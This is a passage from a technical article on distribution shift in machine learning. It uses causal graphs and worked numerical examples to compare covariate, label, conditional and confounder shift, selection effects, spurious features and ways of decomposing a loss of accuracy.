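In this overlap, the definition and the graph can lead to different remedies. In the earlier example of repeat measurements (Xi), nurses in the source hospital might take them for all patients with a fever (Xc) and no others, while nurses in the target hospital take them for everyone. An analyst who knew only that this was covariate shift would try importance weights. But 76% of target patients have a repeat measurement and no fever, a combination that never occurs in the source, so reweighting the source patients cannot represent them. An analyst who also had the graph would have reason to drop Xi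 from the model. The rule that uses fever alone is still right for 88% of target patients, whereas one that used the repeat measurement would flag everyone and be right for 20%.

The derivation also requires that the model can recover Xc from its input. If the records held only the repeat measurement, P(Y=1|Xi=1) would fall from 0.67 in the source to 0.2 in the target, and the covariate shift would become a concept shift. Tasche proves more generally that when an analyst reduces the input, by dropping a variable or rounding it, covariate shift is guaranteed to hold only if the reduced input predicts the label as well as the full input did in the source. In his example, a continuous input X has standard deviation 1 in each class, with mean 0 for negative cases and 1.5 for positive ones, and 30% of source cases are positive. The target inputs are normally distributed around 2.5, and P(Y|X)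 is invariant. The full input gives the correct share of positive cases in the target, 76%. If we record only whether X exceeds 0.75 and apply the source probabilities to the two groups, we get 56%.

Label shift survives any such reduction, which is what the confusion-matrix method relies on.

If D points into Xc instead, the same steps give

P(Y|Xc,D) = P(Y) P(Xc|Y,D) / P(Xc|D).

Now the factor that depends on D also depends on Y, so it does not cancel, and P(Y|Xc) changes unless the changes happen to balance, as with the three-level fever. They can't balance when fever is only present or absent, because if P(Y) and P(Y|Xc) both stayed the same, P(Xc) would too, and nothing would have changed. A conditional shift that acts on Xc is therefore a concept shift in the broad sense, but that name leaves out what the graph shows, which is that P(Y) is invariant and the change lies in how the label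 produces the input. Concept shift normally requires new labels, but if the cause is a batch of thermometers that read half a degree high, recalibration is enough.

Zou and colleagues avoid these double classifications by naming a shift after the mechanism that changed. They use "covariate" and "concept" only when X causes Y, and "conditional" only when Y causes X. This makes the names mutually exclusive, but assigning one requires knowing which variable causes the other.

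### Labels that the input determines

If the input determines the label, label shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so it is also a covariate shift. Dive into Deep Learning notes that this holds even when Y causes X.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) illustrates the overlap with two classes whose inputs are uniformly distributed over separate ranges. Suppose a blood test gives readings between 0 and 1 for healthy people and between 1 and 2 for infected people, and the infection rate rises from 20% to 50%. The readings within each group keep the same distribution, and each reading still implies the same label. The density ratio used to correct for covariate shift is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for readings below 1 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for readings above 1. These are also the weights that label-shift correction gives to healthy and infected people, so both corrections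 give the same result. *Dive into Deep Learning* still recommends label-shift methods in such cases, because a few label proportions are easier to estimate than a density ratio over high-dimensional inputs such as images.

A covariate shift need not also be a label shift. If the infected people in the target town all had readings between 1 and 1.5, each reading would still determine the label, but P(X|Y) would have changed. P(Y|X) can change even if the input determines the label in the source domain. If a faulty machine moved the healthy range to between 0.5 and 1.5, a reading of 1.2 could come from either group.

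An input rarely determines its label with certainty, but some inputs come close. If label shift multiplies the odds of a label by four, a probability of 99% becomes 99.7%, while a probability of 60% becomes 86%. Mistaking label shift for covariate shift therefore does little harm to a model that recognises clear photographs, but more to one that diagnoses an infection from a fever.

### One change in the inputs, three answers

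In the source town, 24% of people have X=1. Suppose unlabelled data from a target town show 48%. Since P(X) has changed, this can't be a pure concept shift, but any of the other three kinds can explain it.

Under covariate shift, P(Y=1|X=1) is still 0.67. In the fever example, label shift raises it to 0.90, and conditional shift lowers it to 0.33 if the second illness has raised P(X=1|Y=0) to 0.4 and left P(X=1|Y=1) at 0.8.

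| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| X=1, Y=1 | 0.320 | 0.434 | 0.160 |
| X=1, Y=0 | 0.160 | 0.046 | 0.320 |
| X=0, Y=1 | 0.027 | 0.109 | 0.040 |
| X=0, Y=0 | 0.493 | 0.411 | 0.480 |
| P(X=1) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| P(Y=1) | 0.347 | 0.543 | 0.200 |
| P(Y=1\|X=1) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy of Y=X | 81% | 85% | 64% |
| Most accurate rule | Y=X | Y=X | Always Y=0 |

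All three columns are consistent with the unlabelled data, but they don't all lead to the same decision. A clinic that treats anyone whose probability of infection exceeds 80% would treat everyone with a fever if the second column were true, and nobody if the first or third were.

Choosing a column requires an assumption about the graph. If X is drinking from the well and the well is equally dangerous in both towns, the first column is right. If X is a fever, the first column is hard to justify because infections cause fevers. To choose between the other two, the analyst has to know whether the infection has spread or something else has started to cause fevers. The third column also requires an assumption about how many infected people have a fever. Without it, conditional shift allows any probability from 0 to 42%, as the previous section showed.

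Factorizable joint shift, the family of combined label and covariate shifts that Tasche (2026) studies, includes the first two columns and everything between them. Its condition is

P_T(x,y) / P_S(x,y) = h(x) g(y).

If g is constant this is covariate shift, and if h is constant it is label shift. In general,

P_T(y|x) = g(y) P_S(y|x) / Σ_z g(z) P_S(z|x),

so the shift multiplies the odds of Y=1 by k = g(1)/g(0) for every input. The source odds for people with X=1 are 2, which gives P_T(Y=1|X=1) = 2k/(1 + 2k). Covariate shift has k = 1 and a probability of 0.67, and label shift has k = 4.75 and a probability of 0.90. For any other positive k, we can choose h so that 48% of people have X=1. The unlabelled data therefore allow every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Even this family leaves out the third column, where the odds of infection fall by a factor of four for people with a fever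 and rise by half for people without one.

A common expectation-maximisation algorithm for estimating label proportions moves through this family step by step. Tasche extends it from categories to labels of any type. The algorithm first applies the source model to the target inputs and averages the predicted probabilities, which gives an infection rate of 35%, the answer under covariate shift. It then adjusts the model's odds to fit that rate, averages the new predictions, and repeats. The next two estimates are 44% and 49%, and the sequence converges to 54%, the answer under label shift. Tasche shows that every round defines a factorizable joint shift that reproduces the target inputs exactly. We therefore can't use the fit to decide when to stop, and running the algorithm to convergence is justified only if we assume label shift or a similar constraint.

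Experience with such algorithms suggests that the choice matters in practice. González and colleagues simulated several kinds of shift and tested six methods for estimating the share of positive cases. Many methods known to be robust to label shift did poorly under other kinds, and none handled every kind.

Instead of choosing a single graph, one can assign probabilities to the possible changes. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* gives an example in which Y is normally distributed with mean zero and variance θ_Y, and X equals Y plus independent noise with mean zero and variance θ_X. The target inputs determine only the sum θ_Y + θ_X, so they cannot separate a change in P(Y) from a change in P(X|Y). The paper puts gamma priors on the two variances, with shapes 3 and 1.5 and the same scale, and shows that observing the sum narrows the plausible values of θ_Y,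 especially when the sum is small.

This is true, but it helps less with prediction than it seems to. The best prediction of Y from X is X multiplied by θ_Y/(θ_Y + θ_X). For gamma variables with the same scale, this ratio is independent of the sum θ_Y + θ_X, so seeing the target inputs leaves its expected value at 2/3. In this example, the prior alone determines the multiplier. That is reasonable if the prior comes from many earlier domains, which is how the method is meant to work, but the prior then contains the assumption about the shift.

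### What data from the target domain can test

With no target data, we can check only properties of the source: whether Xi is independent of Y given Xc, how nearly the input determines the label, and whether a classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. None of these shows what will change in the target. If there are several labelled source domains, we can test all four independences among them. A distribution that was the same in five hospitals may well be the same in a sixth, but that is an extrapolation we cannot test with data from the five.

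Unlabelled target data show whether P(X) has changed and whether the source covers the target inputs. A change in P(X) rules out pure concept shift, and an unchanged P(X) rules out covariate shift. As González and colleagues point out, P(X) can change only if P(Y) or P(X|Y) changes, but the inputs alone do not show which.

Unlabelled data can also refute label shift. If infected and uninfected people have fevers at the same rates as in the source, between 10% and 80% of a town must have a fever, whatever the infection rate. If 90% of the target town had a fever, solving for the infection rate would give 114%, so P(X|Y) must have changed. Unlabelled data can't refute covariate shift in this way. As long as the source covers the target inputs, weighting the source data by P_T(x)/P_S(x) reproduces the target input distribution exactly, so a match is no evidence that P(Y|X) is invariant. Unlabelled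 data can't refute conditional shift in the fever example either, because changing the fever rates among infected and uninfected people can produce any overall share from 0 to 100%.

An additional input can separate the three answers if we assume that D does not affect it. Suppose that in both towns, 70% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have a cough, whether or not they have a fever. Among people with a fever in the target town, the share with a cough would be 53% in the covariate-shift column, 65% in the label-shift column and 37% in the conditional-shift column. We can measure this share without testing anyone for the infection. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves a general result of this type. It allows the label and some of the inputs to shift together, and assumes that the distribution of the other inputs given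 these stays the same. The unlabelled target inputs then determine the whole shift if the source distributions for the different labels are linearly independent. In the example, this means that infected and uninfected people must have coughs at different rates. The assumption that D does not affect coughs would fail if the second illness also caused them, and the unlabelled data might not reveal this.

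Labels from the target domain let us test all four independences directly. The three answers for P(Y=1|X=1) are at least 24 percentage points apart. If we test 25 feverish people for the infection, the standard error is at most 10 points. That is usually precise enough to tell 33% from 90%, and often precise enough to tell 67% from either. Detecting smaller differences takes more labels, and a test that finds no difference doesn't prove that a distribution is invariant.

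Sometimes only the total of the labels is known, as when a health authority publishes a town's infection rate. Rates of 35%, 54% and 20% would each suggest a different column. But a total does not determine P(Y|X). With an infection rate of 20% and fevers in 48% of people, P(Y=1|X=1) is 0.33 under the second illness but 0.40 under a factorizable joint shift.

Even complete labels from both domains may not be enough to determine the direction of causation. In the hospitals where nurses changed their habits, D points only into Xi. The data would have the same independences whether infection caused fever or fever caused infection, because D has no arrow into either of them. The direction doesn't matter for the target hospital, because P(Y|Xc), and therefore the best rule, is the same in both graphs. It would matter at a third hospital where more people have fevers for some other reason. If Xc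 caused Y, the old rule would still give the right probabilities there, but because Y causes Xc, it would give too many patients a high probability of infection.

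## Hidden causes, selection and spurious features

P(Y|X) can differ between domains even if D has no arrow into X or Y. The four graphs contain only X, Y and D, but most data come from systems that also include causes that nobody measured and processes that determine which cases are recorded.

### A common cause missing from the data

Suppose a model predicts whether a resort's beach will be full (Y=1) from whether an ice cream kiosk sells out (X=1). Neither affects the other, but both depend on whether the day is hot (U=1), which the data do not record. On hot days the kiosk sells out with probability 0.8 and the beach fills with probability 0.9. On other days the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. In the source resort 50% of days are hot, compared with 90% in the target resort. The causal graph therefore has the arrows D→U, U→X and U→Y.

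When the kiosk has not sold out, the chance of a full beach depends on how likely it is that the day was hot anyway. In the source resort that probability is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so

P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.2×0.9 + 0.8×0.1 = 0.26.

In the target resort it is 0.18/0.26 = 0.69, so

P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.69×0.9 + 0.31×0.1 = 0.65.

The best prediction for these days therefore changes from "not full" to "full".

| | Source | Target |
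|---|---|---|
| P(X=1) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| P(Y=1) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| P(Y=1\|X=1) | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| P(Y=1\|X=0) | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| P(X=1\|Y=1) | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| P(X=1\|Y=0) | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of Y=X | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy of always predicting Y=1 | 50% | 82% |

Only one mechanism, P(U), changed, but P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) all differ, so the shift is none of the four standard kinds. The source rule is equally accurate in both resorts because it is right on 74% of hot days and 74% of other days. Monitoring the error rate would again miss the change.

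The beach is full on 82% of days, but the standard corrections give different answers. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would keep the rule Y=X and estimate 62%. One who assumed label shift would solve 0.74 = 0.74q + 0.26(1 − q), where q is the proportion of days when the beach is full, and conclude that it is full every day.

Butler and colleagues call this a confounder shift, after the statistical term for a common cause, and consider it particularly important in healthcare. If the data included U, the difficulty would disappear, because P(Y|X,U) is the same in both resorts.

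### Drift in confounders and in intermediate mechanisms

Barboza and colleagues classify shifts over time by which part of the causal model changed. Exogenous drift changes the distribution of a variable that has no causes in the graph. Endogenous drift changes how a variable responds to its causes, which they call target drift when that variable is the label. Confounder drift changes a common cause. Structural drift adds or removes arrows, as when a new tax begins to affect demand for a product.

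For confounder drift, they consider a graph in which C causes both X and Y, and X may also cause Y. They prove that if only P(C) changes, P(Y|X) may change but P(Y|do(X),C) does not, where do(X) means setting X to a value rather than observing it. In their medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe cases become rarer, the association between treatment and recovery changes, even though the treatment works as well as before at each level of severity. The treatment's average effect over all patients, which depends on P(Y|do(X)), can also change because the mix of severities has changed.

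When the confounder C is missing from the inputs, a change in the spurious association is a change in P(Y|X). The invariant quantity is P(Y|X,C), given any other direct causes of Y. The paper's discussion of confounder drift is less careful than its proposition, because it attributes the fall in accuracy to spurious associations instead of a change in P(Y|X).

A second proposition covers the case where the mechanism of an intermediate variable M changes but the mechanism of the label Y stays fixed. The distribution of Y given all its direct causes is then invariant, but P(Y|A) may change if A causes M. If B is an effect of M, P(Y|B) is guaranteed to be invariant when B d-separates M from Y.

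The filter on the well shows why this matters. It was a concept shift, with an arrow from D to Y, because the graph contained only drinking and illness. But the filter acts on how many bacteria people swallow, so a fuller graph is

drinking → bacteria → illness,

with D pointing at the bacteria. P(illness|drinking) still changes, but P(illness|bacteria) does not. A hospital that measured the bacteria could keep using its old model. Whether the filter changes the rule from input to label therefore depends on what the hospital measures.

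Barboza and colleagues also simulated each type of drift and tracked the input distribution and a fitted estimate of P(Y|X). They conclude that each type leaves a characteristic signature, but exogenous and confounder drift both changed both measures. One reason may be that they estimated P(Y|X) with logistic regression. If that model is misspecified, the fitted estimate can change when only the input distribution does, as with the straight line fitted to a parabola. They acknowledge that observations alone do not necessarily identify which mechanism changed.

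### Recovering the effect of a hidden cause from proxies

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about U. In the resorts, let W record whether the local bus driver wears short sleeves, with probability 0.7 on hot days and 0.3 on others, whatever the kiosk sells. Suppose we also have labelled data from a second source resort, where 80% of days are hot. On days when the kiosk does not sell out, the figures are:

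| | P(W=1\|X=0) | P(Y=1\|X=0) |
|---|---|---|
| First source resort | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Second source resort | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Target resort | 0.577 | unknown |

Both columns are averages over hot and other days, with the same weights within each resort. The points for all three resorts must therefore lie on one straight line, and the two source resorts determine it:

P(Y=1|X=0) = 2 P(W=1|X=0) − 0.5.

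For the target resort this gives 0.65, the right answer, without any target labels or any estimate of how many days were hot.

*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* develops this idea for general data, using a "bridge function" to convert the proxy into a prediction. Here the bridge function is 1.5 when W=1 and −0.5 when W=0, and averaging it over W gives the line. The proxy must depend on the domain only through U. If U takes k values, the method needs at least k source domains and a proxy with at least k values, and the domains must differ enough for the equations to have a unique solution. If U is continuous, no finite number of domains is enough in general, though according to the paper, the error should shrink as domains are added if the relationships are smooth.

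One source domain can be enough if the data also include a "concept", a variable that carries all of X's direct influence on Y. Both the concept and the proxy must then be available in the target domain. The paper tested the two approaches on chest X-rays, predicting whether a radiologist's report recorded no abnormality. It resampled the data to change how strongly this label was associated with the patient's sex. The report's text served as the concept and the patient's age as the proxy. The method recovered much of the performance of a model trained on target data when it used a concept, but with two source domains instead, it did no better than similar models that used source data alone.

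The paper suggests that the domains may have been too few or too similar for the amount of noise. The value corresponding to P(U=1) was 0.1 in one source and 0.2 in the other. In the resort example, two source resorts with nearly the same weather would give two nearby points, and a small sampling error in either would greatly change the slope of the line.

### Selection into the data

P(Y|X) can also change because of how cases enter the data. Let R=1 if a case is recorded, so every dataset contains only cases with R=1. If recording differs between domains, the graph has an arrow from D to R.

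If recording depends only on the input, the graph is D→R←X→Y. Restricting the data to recorded examples (R=1) opens the path at the collider R, but conditioning on X blocks it again. P(Y|X) is therefore invariant across domains, and the shift is covariate shift. If recording also depends on the label, the graph has a second path, D→R←Y, which conditioning on X does not block, so P(Y|X) may differ between domains.

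Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Writing r(x,y) for the probability that a case with input x and label y is recorded, the odds among recorded cases are

P(Y=1|x,R=1) / P(Y=0|x,R=1) = [P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x)] × [r(x,1) / r(x,0)].

The last factor is 1 if recording depends on x alone. If recording depends on y alone, the factor is the same for every input, as in label shift.

Of every 100 people in the original town with the well, 16 drank from it and fell ill, 8 drank and stayed well, 4 fell ill without drinking, and 72 did neither. Suppose a clinic's files contain everyone who fell ill and everyone who drank from the well, because all the drinkers came in for a check. Two thirds of the drinkers in the files are ill, as in the town, but all four of the non-drinkers are ill, because healthy non-drinkers had no reason to come in. In the files, people who avoided the well therefore appear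 to be at greater risk. A model trained on the files would predict illness for everyone and be correct for 20% of the town, while the rule Y=X is correct for 88%.

Weighting each case by 1/r(x,y) undoes the selection if every kind of case has some chance of being in the files. If the clinic had also recorded a tenth of the healthy people who did not drink from the well, 36% of the non-drinkers in its files would be ill. Giving each of those healthy people a weight of ten would restore the true figure of 5%. The original files leave them out altogether, so reweighting cannot correct the figure.

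Selection of this kind is common in medicine. Butler and colleagues observe that a model developed on hospital admissions may not suit primary care, because a general practitioner has often already chosen which patients to refer. If the model's inputs include everything that influenced the referral, selection depends on X alone. If the doctor also relied on an unrecorded impression that is informative about the disease, the hospital's P(Y|X) will not hold in primary care.

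### Colored MNIST

A spurious correlation is an association between an input feature and the label that does not come from the mechanism linking the causal part of the input to the label, and that can differ between domains. The standard demonstration is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The label indicates whether a handwritten digit is below five, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80% of images in one training set, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test set.

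A rule that uses only colour is therefore right for 85% of the training images on average and 10% of the test images. A classifier that recognized every shape correctly would be right for 75% of both. In the 2019 experiments, ordinary training was about 17% accurate on the test images. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training set, was about 67% accurate.

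The causal graph is shape→Y→colour←D. An image with the shape of a low digit and the colour of a high one has a 35% probability of being labelled "low" in the combined training sets and a 96% probability in the test set, so P(Y|X) changes even for a model that uses the whole image. It changes because the labels are noisy, unlike those in the benchmark by Gui and colleagues, where shape determines the label.

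The same model can fail about as badly if the labelling rule changes, for example if the colours still follow the old labels but the people labelling the target images swap the two class names.

| | Training | Colours changed | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of following colour | 85% | 10% | 15% |
| Accuracy of following shape | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Images where shape and colour suggest the same label | 67.5% | 30% | 67.5% |

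Ignoring colour helps if the colours changed, but if the labels were swapped, as with the new definition of sepsis, the images need relabelling. The last row also shows that unlabelled images can reveal the change of colours but not the swap, which is a pure concept shift.

The right method for training a network to ignore colour depends on why colour and label are associated. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider three possible reasons: the label causes the colour, the two have a common cause, or selection links them. Many methods train the network's representation to be independent of the unwanted feature, either overall or among examples with the same label. If useful features, such as shape, don't satisfy the condition a method imposes, the method will penalise the network for using them.

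D-separation shows which condition is correct. If the label causes the colour, the path is shape→Y→colour. Shape and colour are associated overall but independent among images with the same label, so only the second condition is correct. If the label and colour share a common cause U, the path is shape→Y←U→colour. Y is a collider, so shape and colour are independent overall but not among images with the same label, and only the first condition is correct. If selection depends on the label and colour, the path is shape→Y→R←colour, and the second condition is again correct. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single condition of this type is valid for every kind of shift.

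In their own version of Colored MNIST, ordinary training classified 30.9% of test images correctly and invariant risk minimization 50.0%. A method that chose its condition from the known link between colour and label reached 70.4%, but it had the advantage of using that link, which the other two did not.

### Features that separate the label from the domain

The general remedy is to predict Y from a separating set, a set of features S that d-separates D from Y. A model can then learn P(Y|S) from source labels alone.

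Magliacane and colleagues illustrate this with three measurements of blood cells in mice, X1, Y and X3, where X1 affects Y and Y affects X3. The target mice have received a drug that acts on X1 and X3, and the task is to predict Y for them. The graph has the arrows X1→Y→X3, D→X1 and D→X3. This is the Colored MNIST graph with an extra arrow from D to X1, the cause of the label.

Two paths connect D to Y. The path D→X1→Y is blocked if S contains X1. The path D→X3←Y has a collider at X3, so it is blocked only if S leaves X3 out. Only S = {X1} blocks both paths.

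To see what is at stake, let X1 have variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 in the source and 1 in the target. Let Y equal X1 plus noise with variance 1, and let X3 equal Y plus noise with variance 0.25, all normally distributed. The drug adds a further 3 to X3. Fitting the best predictor to the source data for each set of features gives these mean squared errors:

| Features used | Source | Target |
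|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X3 | 0.22 | 6.75 |
| X1 and X3 | 0.20 | 5.96 |

A developer who compared the three models on source data would choose the one with both features, which predicts Y as 0.2 X1 + 0.8 X3. In the target, its predictions are too high by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and more source data would not reduce this error.

Magliacane and colleagues state that with a separating set and unlimited data, the expected error is the same in both domains. This is true in the example because the noise in Y has the same variance for every value of X1, but not in general. When more people drank from an equally dangerous well, P(Y|X) stayed the same but the accuracy of the best rule fell from 88% to 78%. A separating set guarantees that the source predictor is also the best predictor from those features in the target, but target cases may be harder to predict.

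S is hard to find without knowing the graph, because testing whether Y is independent of D given S requires target labels. Magliacane and colleagues instead look for other independences in the data that, together with their assumptions, imply this one. Suppose the source mice also differ in some outside condition, such as age. If age is associated with Y but independent of Y given X1, and independent of X3 given Y, then {X1} must be a separating set. An automated theorem prover checks such implications, and the method makes no prediction if it finds no suitable set. In 2018 the method could handle about seven variables on a laptop.

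### The price of invariance

In the target mice, the best predictor that uses both features subtracts the drug's effect from X3 and has an error of 0.2. The invariant predictor has an error of 1 because it leaves out the more informative measurement. Magliacane and colleagues call this increase in error "incomplete information bias". They use "transfer bias" for the error from using a relationship that has changed. A separating set removes the transfer bias but loses any information in the features it leaves out.

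The invariant predictor is better only when the shift is large enough. If the drug adds δ to X3, the source predictor with both features has a target error of 0.2 + 0.64δ², which is lower than the invariant predictor's error of 1 when δ is less than about 1.1. In their simulations too, separating sets helped most when the intervention was large and seemed to do worse than ordinary feature selection when it was small.

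A few target labels can recover some of the discarded information. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, study problems in which the label causes the inputs, so a model restricted to causes of the label would have nothing to use. They assume that the domains differ only in the distribution of a hidden common cause of the label and some input features, such as the background of a photograph. Their method learns a predictor from the features this cause does not directly affect and a separate representation of the rest. In a new domain, it adds a linear correction based on that representation, which needs only a few labelled examples to fit.

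The shift can affect even the first predictor, because the hidden cause also influences the label and so P(Y) can differ between domains. In Jiang and Veitch's graph, the distribution of the stable features given Y is invariant, so these features undergo label shift. They note that the guarantee for their invariant predictor requires P(Y) to be constant, though they expect the predictor to help even when P(Y) varies.

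### When no separating set exists

If D points directly to Y, no set of features can make the two independent, because a direct arrow has no intermediate variable to condition on. Magliacane and colleagues therefore assume this arrow is absent. They call the assumption strong but argue that something like it is necessary, because predicting the target labels seems impossible in general without any knowledge of how they arise.

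The assumption is sometimes reasonable. Disabling a single gene in a mouse directly affects that gene's expression, so a model that predicts the expression of a different gene is probably safe. The assumption also becomes easier to satisfy as more variables are measured. If the data include only drinking and illness, the filter on the well points to the label and no separating set exists, but measuring the bacteria provides one.

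Data can occasionally show that there is no arrow from D to Y. Suppose some effect of Y is independent of D given a set of variables that contains neither Y nor any of its effects. Under faithfulness, an arrow from D to Y would make that effect depend on D given the same set, so the arrow must be absent.

A hidden common cause can also mean that no set of observed features separates D from Y. In the resort example, the path D→U→Y is open whether or not the model uses ice cream sales, and only conditioning on the weather, U, would block it. Dropping features therefore cannot help, and the remedies are to measure the weather, find proxies for it or collect target labels.

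### Ink on photographs of skin lesions

Butler and colleagues apply this reasoning to models that detect melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a lesion that worries them, and the ink shows in the photograph. A model can learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer and then fail at a hospital with different marking habits. This worked example includes no new measurements, but it draws on earlier studies that found such failures.

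In their graph, the disease U determines both the biopsy result Y and the skin's appearance A. The dermatologist sees A and decides whether to add ink markings M, and this habit varies by hospital D, so the graph includes A→M and D→M. The photograph X shows both the skin and the markings.

If the model could observe A directly, the ink would be harmless, because A blocks the path from D through M to Y. The repeat measurements were likewise harmless to a model that relied on temperature. But the model receives only the pixels and has to infer A from them. Suppose that half of the lesions it finds ambiguous are malignant, and that dermatologists at the source hospital, who see the skin more clearly, mark 80% of the malignant ones and 20% of the benign ones. A marked lesion in this group then has an 80% chance of being malignant. At a hospital that marks every lesion, the chance is only 50%,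 so the model will flag too many lesions as malignant.

Butler and colleagues suggest editing the ink out of the training images, or training on data from several hospitals with different habits and penalising features associated with the hospital. Both remedies have the drawback described above, since the ink did help with ambiguous lesions at the source hospital. Butler and colleagues ask whether enough signal remains without it.

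They also note that referral and biopsy practices may create an association between the hospital and the biopsy result, and removing the ink does not address this. If a hospital chooses which lesions to biopsy only by how they look, selection depends on A alone and does not affect P(Y|A). If its doctors also consider family history, which a photograph does not show, lesions that look the same can have different chances of being malignant at different hospitals, even in photographs without ink.

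## Dividing a loss of accuracy between changed inputs and a changed rule

When P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, a developer who wants to know what to fix has to divide the loss of accuracy between them. Suppose that 60% of the target town drinks from the well instead of 24%, and that the target town also has a filter. The source rule, Y=X, has these error rates:

| | 24% drink from the well | 60% drink from the well |
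|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.0% | 22.1% |
| Filter | 20.0% | 42.1% |

The extra drinkers alone add 10.1 points and the filter alone adds 8, but together they add 30.1. The remaining 12 points arise because the filter raises the share of drinkers the rule gets wrong from one third to two thirds, and the town now has more drinkers. Both changes are needed to produce these points, so any division of the loss between them depends on a convention.

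### Comparing the rule on shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the fact that P(Y|X) can only be compared on inputs that occur in both domains. They define a third distribution over inputs, written here as P_C for "common":

P_C(x) ∝ P_S(x) P_T(x) / (P_S(x) + P_T(x)).

It is high where both domains have many cases and zero where either has none. Let R_S(x) be the model's average loss on source cases with input x, and R_T(x) its average loss on target cases with that input. Write E_S, E_T and E_C for averages over inputs drawn from P_S, P_T and P_C. The rise in loss, E_T[R_T] − E_S[R_S], is then the sum of three terms:

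- harder shared inputs: E_C[R_S] − E_S[R_S]
- changed rule: E_C[R_T] − E_C[R_S]
- new inputs: E_T[R_T] − E_C[R_T]

The first term changes the inputs from the source's to those common to both domains. The second keeps those common inputs and changes P(Y|X) from the source's to the target's. The third changes the inputs from the common ones to the target's. The three terms add up exactly to the total loss of accuracy because the intermediate averages cancel.

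Take a model with three possible inputs:

| Input | Source share | Target share | Common share | Source loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | unknown |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | unknown | 0.5 |

The average loss rises from 0.15 in the source to 0.40 in the target. Only b occurs in both domains, so the common distribution consists entirely of b. Harder shared inputs account for 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 of the increase, because b was already harder than a in the source. The changed rule accounts for 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.10, and new inputs account for 0.40 − 0.3 = 0.10.

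With no source cases at c, nobody can tell whether c was always hard to predict or the rule changed there too. The decomposition attributes the loss to "new inputs" either way.

In the town with more drinkers and a filter, the loss divides into 4.4 points for harder shared inputs, 13.2 for the changed rule and 12.6 for new inputs. Without the filter, the same rise in drinking would have produced a new-inputs term of only 5.7 points. The term is more than twice as large with the filter because Cai and colleagues measure it under the target's P(Y|X), so it includes much of the loss that the two changes cause jointly.

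The changed-rule term can be zero even when P(Y|X) has changed, because a higher loss on some inputs can cancel a lower loss on others, as it can in the overall error rate.

To estimate the terms, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell the domains apart, as in importance weighting. They weight each source case by the probability that its input came from the target, and each target case by the probability that its input came from the source, adjusting both probabilities for unequal sample sizes. These weights are more stable than the density ratio. The method needs only enough target labels to measure the model's loss, which may be far fewer than training a new model would take.

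The result depends on the classifier. If the classifier learned nothing, it would give every case the same weight. The two "common" averages would then equal the source loss and the target loss, and the whole rise in loss would be attributed to a changed rule, even if only P(X) had changed.

### Census records and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict from 2018 US census data whether a person has a job. In one test they left education out of the inputs, trained on West Virginia and applied the model to Maryland. In two others the training data came only or mainly from people aged 25 or under, and the target was the general population. They also studied a classifier of land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards, with a different mix of regions. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage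 points:

| Model | Harder shared inputs | Changed rule | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Jobs, trained only on the young | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Jobs, trained mainly on the young | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, matched representation | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In both age tests, the method correctly found almost no change in the rule. When the source had nobody over 25, training on people of all ages raised target accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were scarce in the source, reweighting the existing data raised it from 69% to 80%. New inputs were the largest term in both cases, so the terms alone would not have led to choosing reweighting in the second. Reweighting was possible there because the source contained some older people, which checking the ages would also have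 shown. Cai and colleagues concede that the boundary between their two input terms is somewhat arbitrary.

For the satellite images, X is the representation that the network computes just before its output. In the second network, domain-adversarial training matched this representation across the domains. That network lost 7.0 points of accuracy between the domains, compared with 7.4 for the ordinary network. Matching reduced the loss from changed inputs but introduced a loss of 5.3 points from a changed rule. Both networks used the same images and labels, so this new loss comes from the representation. Such a loss is expected given the earlier argument about matched representations.

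Some of the 5.3 points may be an artefact. The domain classifier was a logistic regression, and the network had been trained to make the domains hard to distinguish. Any difference in the representation that this classifier misses would count as a changed rule.

### Shapley values for mechanisms

Dividing a loss of accuracy between P(X) and P(Y|X) suits a graph in which X causes Y. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) shows why the graph matters with an example of two systems. In the first, Y causes X, and X equals Y plus standard normal noise. In the second, X causes Y, and Y equals X plus the same kind of noise. In both, the cause is normally distributed with variance 1, its mean moves from μ₁ to μ₂, and the model predicts Y as φX. The squared error rises by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both systems, so an analyst can't tell from the size of the rise which variable is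 the cause. The analyst should attribute the whole rise to P(Y) if Y is the cause, and to P(X) if X is.

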